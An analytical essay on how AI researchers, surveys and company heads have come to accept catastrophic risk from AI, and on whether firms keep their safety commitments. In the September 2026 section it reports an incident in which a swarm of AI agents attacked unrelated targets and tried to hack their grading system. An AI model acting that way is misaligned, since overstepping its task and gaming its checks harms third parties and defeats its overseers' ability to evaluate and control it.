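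Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people like Dreyfus had skewed the results. They picked 28 people who hadn't replied, pressed them by personal email and got three more answers. The two from the most-cited authors expected human-level AI sooner than their group did on average. But Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people can't represent the hundreds who didn't reply. The comparison also covered only dates, so it didn't show whether those who hadn't replied were less worried about the outcome. If all 71 of the most-cited authors who didn't reply had put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, the average for the full hundred would fall from 8% to about 2%.

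Even so, 8% is hard to reconcile with the "overall comfort" that the AAAI panel had reported four years earlier on behalf of a similarly eminent group. Opinion may have shifted, or the more worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The format could also explain some of the difference, because people who have to fill in five boxes will often put a few percent in the worst one to avoid looking overconfident. Someone who is 92% sure that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe is a sceptic in the ordinary sense, though few people would board a plane with an 8% chance of crashing. Whether the leading researchers of 2013 accepted the risk depends a lot on how small a chance still counts as a reason to act.

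The people who were trying to build AGI gave an average probability of one in four that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, three times as high as the most-cited authors did. Only seven of the 111 people in the AGI group had come just for the conference on risks, so those seven can't account for much of the difference. Most of the group did technical work, and as far as anyone knows, they continued it despite their estimates.

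### What such small samples can show

We can't tell from these studies what percentage of AI researchers accepted the risk in 2010, but they do show that several serious researchers were worried and said so under their own names. Those trying to build AGI had not reached a shared view, since even a group of 21 of them disagreed widely. A survey of 35 people at an Oxford conference in 2011 had similar results, with participants often giving substantial probability to both very good and very bad outcomes.

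Worry about AI wasn't new either. Müller and Bostrom recovered a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. The wording is too different for a direct comparison with 2013, but the poll suggests that acceptance of the risk doesn't simply grow over time as more people hear the argument.

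### Why so few were worried

Part of the doubt came from unfamiliarity with the argument. Burden and colleagues write that in the 2000s, most of the thinking about existential risk from AI took place in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes and in online communities. Bostrom's book brought the subject to a much wider audience in 2014. Before then, a researcher could easily have met only the weak versions of the argument, which Yampolskiy blamed for some of the doubt. The argument concerns machines that competently pursue the wrong goals, which they could do without being self-aware, but some of Kruel's interviewees seem to have been thinking of films. Peter Bentley of University College London said that a pot plant was more likely than an AI to become "self aware" and take over, and he thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would.

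Others, most clearly Goertzel, had thought about the matter and disagreed. One anonymous expert told Kruel that he or she knew the Singularity Institute's work and considered its people thoughtful and highly intelligent, but naive about the nature of human thinking. The AAAI panel had also read some of the earlier writing on intelligence explosions before doubting them. Still, if Goertzel couldn't find a clear statement of the argument after years of contact with the institute, other researchers are unlikely to have rejected the argument's best version.

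Many researchers knew the argument and had not refuted it, but thought it was too early to care. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading researcher on neural networks, told Kruel that some of his colleagues were interested in the risk, "but most don't think it's relevant right now". David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina said he had been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but that he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Alon Halevy of the University of Washington thought making AI friendly would be relatively easy compared with making it reasonably intelligent.

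At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results from the organisers, report that 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. People who expect a danger to arrive after their death, if at all, can reasonably spend little time on it.

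But the belief that human-level AI was far off can't be the whole explanation for researchers' lack of concern. Twenty of Kruel's interviewees gave full sets of dates for human-level AI, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2035. Many of them worked on AGI and probably expected it sooner than the field as a whole did. If they were unconcerned, it was because they expected the machines to be safe or people to make them safe in time.

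The mix of reasons affected what a campaign of persuasion could have achieved in 2010. A good book might have reached people who knew the subject only from films. Goertzel needed better arguments for three particular premises, or evidence from working systems, which nobody could have given him then. Progress in AI itself would do the most to persuade those who thought the question premature, whether or not anyone campaigned. Legg expected this. He told Kruel that the biggest obstacle to work on the risk was cultural rather than financial, and that the subject would remain on the fringe until people began to take seriously the idea of human-level AGI within their lifetimes.

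## How far acceptance of the risk has spread since then

About five years after he co-chaired the AAAI panel, Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their view of the risk because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically. He recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no urgent need to act, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed too alarmist.

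His main explanation was that machines had begun to interpret images and sound. For decades researchers had written programs that planned and reasoned, assuming that another system would supply a description of the surroundings, but no system did this well until deep learning. Deep learning used ideas from the mid-1980s that many researchers had given up on, and it worked only once it had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu had also taken a commercial interest on a scale new to the field.

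None of these reasons to expect powerful AI sooner is a reason to think it dangerous. Selman noted that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. He expected agreement to be harder than it had been for the biologists at Asilomar in 1975, who could make their experiments much safer by containing them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars would also need autonomous control. He thought they had a better chance of agreeing to build in safeguards, such as a separate program that monitors an AI while it runs.

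### Four surveys, 2016 to 2023

Selman gave no figures, but proper surveys began soon afterwards. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported a 2019 survey covering the same conferences, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered them again. The largest of the four surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three more conferences and a journal in autumn 2023.

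| Year of survey | Replies | Want more priority for AI safety | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 48% | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 68% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 69% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% | 5% | 9% |

For the last two columns, respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, they then divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2019 question was similar but not identical.

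Published accounts differ slightly on how many researchers in 2016 wanted AI safety to have more priority. Grace and colleagues gave 48%, Zhang and colleagues 47% and AI Impacts 49%, probably because of rounding or small differences in data cleaning. These differences are small compared with the later rise of about twenty points. A change in the definition of AI safety matters more. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and warned that the new wording might explain some of the increase. But AI Impacts returned to the 2016 wording in 2022 and got almost the same result as in 2019, so the change in opinion looks real, at least among people who answer surveys.

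Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT's release. The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months earlier, and a year of intense publicity after the release added one percentage point. Most of the shift came from people who had wanted "about the same" priority. Their share fell from 38% to 20% between 2016 and 2022, while the share who wanted "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. The share who wanted less barely changed.

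Wanting more safety research is a fairly mild opinion. The definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and only one of its four examples mentioned existential risk. The respondents were also saying what society should do, which did not commit them personally to anything.

Researchers' estimates of the danger have hardly moved. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average in 2023 was 9%, against 8% among the most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question ten years earlier. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. In the same period, researchers moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047.

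If progress in AI were enough to make researchers think it dangerous, those figures should have gone up. They can still be consistent with the growing support for safety research, because respondents were estimating how badly things would go once such machines existed, and that estimate needn't change when the expected date moves closer. But a 5% chance of disaster in twenty-four years is a much better reason to fund research now than a 5% chance in forty-five.

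AI Impacts also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, including things people care about. In 2022, 58% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, and 40% thought it less valuable.

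The 2023 survey suggests that competition alone doesn't explain the speed of AI development. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption matches the case in the two-company race where a rule binds both companies. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Nearly two thirds therefore didn't choose to slow down, although 58% of those surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Some may have thought that people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved, or that nobody would use the extra time well.

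### How far to trust the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. People could then use almost any answer to support an alarming conclusion.

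The required assumption can't explain the results by itself. Grace and colleagues also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without asking respondents to assume that such machines would exist. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, a larger share than for the question Dietterich criticised.

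He had better grounds for doubting that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. In both 2022 and 2023, one group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and another estimated the chance that it would do so because humans couldn't control it. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are presumably better with numbers, but many who answer 5% may mean only that they can't rule it out.

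Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. This ambiguity is a serious obstacle to turning acceptance of the risk into standards. Two researchers might both answer 5%, but if one was thinking of an engineered virus and the other of a machine that resists being switched off, they would want different tests.

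Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that at least one survey should ask researchers what they think about the risk.

The large majority who never reply are a bigger worry. After the 2016 survey, Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, wrote that nearly four times as many people had ignored the invitation as had answered it, and that nobody knew their views. She and her colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by offering money and inviting people to answer questions about "progress in the field", without mentioning extinction. Three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question about good and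 bad outcomes. The researchers also compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country.

That is reassuring about 2016, but by 2023 the surveys were well known. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. In the 2019 survey, those who replied had published less influential work, by a standard measure, than those who didn't, which partly supports her suspicion. If none of the people who ignored the 2023 survey would have given a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 38%. The true share is surely higher than 6%, but any estimate depends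 heavily on the unknown views of those who didn't reply.

The 2019 respondents were also more likely than the others to work at universities, and 82% of the 2016 respondents worked at one. These surveys are therefore poor evidence of opinion inside the companies building the most advanced systems, however well they represent AI researchers as a whole.

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", to avoid suggesting extinction as an answer. In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers responded, a response rate of 7.6%. The team published the results in March 2026.

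Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were deliberate harm by people using AI (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job loss (7%). Another 4% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 2% about advanced AI in general and 1% about people losing their power to act. Even if existential risk and these last three answers all count as fear of what powerful AI might do by itself, they total about 10%.

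O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also think the 2023 survey's framing undermines its findings. But the two surveys measured different things. The open question let each person name only one thing, so it measured their top priority. Someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster and still worry most about fake videos in next month's election. Worries about deliberate harm could also include a terrorist using an engineered virus, which is a global catastrophic risk by most definitions.

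Some 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. About half considered AGI inevitable, and this group was more likely to worry about existential risk or control, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may have been different people within the group, though anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable has some reason to hold both views. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

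A smaller survey gives a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111 graduate students, academics, engineers and AI safety researchers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and even if all of them agreed, so did about 75% of the other respondents.

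On the other hand, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% total 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have held both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, just as someone can think that engineers should worry about a bridge collapsing and that newspapers exaggerate the danger. But it means that the same survey of 111 people can be cited accurately to show either that three quarters of the experts surveyed think researchers should be concerned or that nearly half think the risks are overstated.

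Many of the respondents knew little about the arguments. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew such terms were more worried. For instance, 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

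Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, which would support Yampolskiy's faith in education. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that the risk is exaggerated. Field also tested a little education by having each respondent read a short passage, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people split among four passages and less than five minutes of reading, the test could have detected only a large effect, so a good book or a long argument with a colleague might still change minds.

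### What company heads have said

These surveys all predate 2026, when the most striking change took place among the people who run AI companies. Some of them, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had publicly accepted the risk by 2023, when they signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Lazar and colleagues replied at the time that if the industry's leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They concluded that most signatories must believe the danger was still some way off. But in the race models, stopping alone may achieve nothing, so a leader who thought the danger was close might still carry on, and doing so is no proof of insincerity. Signing doesn't prove sincerity either, because it is what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement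 that is as easy to make when false as when true. A chief executive who privately thought extinction absurd could have signed to look responsible or to make the product sound powerful.

Signing an open letter can commit someone to little. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and within four months he had announced his own AI company, xAI.

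By the summer of 2026, employees were publicly raising a more specific concern. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

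The letter goes further than the 2023 statement by naming competition as the obstacle and asking for something that might remove it. It is also milder, because it doesn't mention extinction and asks for the option of slowing down, which someone who hopes never to use it could also support. Signing was probably a little riskier for an employee than for a chief executive, but much less so when a thousand colleagues and the chief scientist had signed too. Nobody knows how many people saw the letter and decided not to sign, so the 1,171 signatures can't be turned into a percentage.

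### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was slight, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

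He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he didn't propose that they stop training models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and speed limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did.

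Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival companies backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, apparently overlooking the 2023 letter, which Musk signed.

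A developer can accept the risk and still see little point in a pause, as Amodei did in 2023. He signed the extinction statement that year, but thought the pause others were proposing made little sense because nobody could have used the time. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a rich source of evidence for such research, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had accepted the danger throughout, but had changed his mind about how near it was and what a delay would achieve.

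His critics saw other motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who endorsed the essay within an hour, rents large amounts of data-centre capacity to Anthropic. The companies were also under pressure. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Members of Congress were demanding action, and elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

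These motives don't exclude real fear, since a company head can be frightened and also want to slow his rivals down and help write the rules. But the motives make the call weaker evidence of what the four men believe than it would have been in a quiet year. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay would be an expensive way to show concern about safety if that was the main reason for it, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

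### Those who aren't persuaded

Some influential people still reject the concern. Field notes that in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. On the weekend of the September call, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Meta employees had signed the July letter, but Berkowitz names nobody from Meta among those who backed Amodei.

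The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected instead that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up. That argument doesn't depend on the risk being small, and some people who accept the risk would agree with it. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know the call had been a bid to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

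Opinion among Chinese developers is much harder to judge, though several prominent Chinese scientists have publicly accepted the risk. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the 2023 extinction statement. He and Andrew Yao helped convene the scientists' meeting that October, and they co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, on managing extreme risks from AI. The same series of meetings led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity and called on states to require safety cases for the most capable systems.

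But these are mostly academics, who don't decide what Chinese companies build. In September 2026 Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm. That is one American reporter's impression, and Chinese company heads may say less in public than American ones, whatever they think. The surveys help very little. Only 8% of those who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked were in China, and the questionnaire was available only in English. In 2019 so few researchers in China answered Zhang and colleagues' survey that the team left them out of one comparison.

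### How much agreement there is

Of the five degrees of agreement, awareness is nearly complete. In 2019, only 3% of the researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey had not already heard of AI safety. Acceptance is also widespread, but its extent depends on how likely someone must think a disaster is to count as accepting the risk. Most researchers who answer surveys, and the heads of the leading Western companies, put the chance at 5% or more, but very few researchers expect a catastrophe. The researchers' median estimate was already 5% in 2016, so much of this acceptance is older than the publicity about it.

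Researchers and company heads now seem to disagree about how much priority the risk deserves. Most researchers want more safety work than there is now, but in 2024 few ranked catastrophe as their top worry. Company heads now say that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed. This is almost the reverse of the original proposal's prediction that a few worried outsiders would gradually win over the people building AI. The people in charge of building it are now warning of the danger, while many university researchers think the warnings are overstated.

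Willingness to make sacrifices because of the risk is rarer than acceptance of it, and harder to measure. Coxon gave up a job. In 2019, 31% of researchers told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The field may therefore contain more people who would make sacrifices on principle, though the question was hypothetical and concerned a different danger. Apart from letting in evaluators, the heads of the companies have offered to make sacrifices mainly on condition that others do too.

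Such an offer depends on common knowledge, which they only partly have so far. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. The September endorsements did the same for the companies' leaders, since each now knows that the other three have publicly called for a slower pace, though none can yet be sure that the others will keep to it. Researchers may be further from common knowledge than their bosses. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many who privately gave extinction a one in twenty chance may therefore have assumed that anyone who worried aloud didn't understand the subject.

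The largest gap is between countries. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. So even if all four company heads are sincere and trust each other completely, how long they are willing to delay depends on Chinese developers, who have not agreed to anything.

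## Whether accepting the risk has changed what AI companies do

The company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026 had been making safety promises since 2023. The older promises are better evidence than the new ones of how accepting the risk affects what companies do, because some have come due and outsiders have checked whether the companies kept them.

### What experts wanted, and what companies do

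In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 51 who replied. Of these, 98% agreed that companies should assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The survey covered 50 practices, and on average 85% of respondents supported each one. Only 16% disagreed with the most unpopular practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capability.

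In GovAI's 2023 survey, people who worked at AI companies agreed most strongly with the proposed safety measures. Their average agreement was 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people from civil society and 1.16 for academics. So by 2023 the companies already employed people who took the danger seriously and largely agreed on what to do about it. But GovAI had chosen its respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Such people advise on safety but usually don't decide when a model goes on sale.

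Their colleagues may have felt differently. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 people, about half of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". Another interviewee thought most technical AI researchers would oppose any governance of their work. A third said computer scientists knew that somebody would have to build institutions to control what they were making, "but they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job".

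All three accepted, or at least didn't dispute, that the technology was risky and needed governing, but they left the governing to others. Many interviewees also described themselves as exceptions among colleagues who didn't care. Nathan and Hyams suggest that either scientists care more than they admit to one another, or people who agree to such an interview are unusually interested in policy. Fifteen interviews can't settle which is right. If the first is right, scientists need to know that their colleagues share their concern, and more persuasion would be wasted on them because they already agree.

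The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best check on what companies now do. It covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Practice | Support among experts in 2023 | What the nine companies did by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release | 98% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did both. Meta did less, xAI's tests had large gaps, and the other four showed little or nothing |
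| Bring in outside testers before release | 98% | The leading three did, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid for some of the testing |
| Commission independent audits | 98% | Almost none did |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 16th most popular of 50 | Four companies had weakened promises to do this |
| Treat use inside the company like a public release | 45th of 50 | Only OpenAI disclosed how outside tests related to internal use, and those tests came after a period of broad internal use |

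The companies have done best at testing their own models and worst at letting someone else check the results. A company learns useful things about its product from its own tests and can keep embarrassing results to itself, but an independent auditor might publish them or delay a release. The experts in the GovAI survey agreed on nearly everything, but they gave the least support to notifying other companies before a release, avoiding capability jumps, and letting researchers from other companies examine a model. The first and third of these practices would have shown companies what their rivals were doing, and the second would have held them to a common pace.

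### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its model. The researchers searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

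The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had only five months to act on its promises, but the eight companies that signed in September 2023 had more than a year and averaged only 45%.

Scores varied considerably between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, since describing security measures can help attackers. The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because these rewards only work if people know about them. Labelling AI-made images and sound averaged 92%, but many companies earned full marks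 because they made no such products.

Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step in the right direction, so OpenAI could score 83% without fully meeting 83% of its commitments. They also couldn't tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the researchers suspected that these companies' normal business already fitted the commitments better than later signers' did. If so, the commitments the White House collected mostly described what these companies were already doing.

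In May 2024, 16 companies made more ambitious promises at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they said they would not develop or deploy AI systems if they couldn't sufficiently reduce the risks. They also promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, before the next summit in February 2025. More signatories joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

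*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contained twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published the frameworks they promised, though xAI's was only a draft. The other two frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had no framework in mid-2026.

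Biotechnology has a similar gap. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees helped set up a voluntary group of companies that make custom DNA and screen customers' orders. He had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to someone who released it. Others in the field now admire the group as a model, but it covers only around 80% of orders, and a terrorist would presumably order from a company outside it.

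A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are less damning than they look, because the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods and nobody yet knows how to meet some of the criteria. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without developing new methods.

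The scoring measured written commitments, not conduct. Even on paper, the frameworks left companies a lot of room, with phrases such as "may consider" attached to serious steps like pausing development. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. xAI scored as well as Anthropic on what risk managers call tone from the top, because it wrote gravely in its framework about losing control of AI. But it scored 5%, the lowest of all, on the measures it would take to reduce the risk.

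### Promises to pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections, and it would pause development and release if it couldn't do so in time. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, which is good evidence for Amodei's "race to the top".

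The policy also changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for the first time, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons. That same month it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It reasoned that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the danger the standard addressed.

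The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. Its justification, which follows the race models, is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment without ever having had to pause under it.

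The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep the ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its models is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
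- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it hasn't yet matched them.

Neither promise covers the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A pause would set a company back most in that case, which is also the dangerous one in the race models. The second promise resembles what Halden's directors might have signed, since it depends on knowing that everyone else will accept the same burden. Strong evidence about every competitor is hard to get, especially when some of them are in China and publish no framework.

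Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. Since the second version, from October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its high standard of safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The new version starts from a lower standard that the company may raise. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that being honest was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

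The rewrite did add some obligations. Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and must explain why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it has met them, although it calls these goals nonbinding. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. These changes give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but Anthropic could still release a model after publishing a report that concluded the risk was unacceptable.

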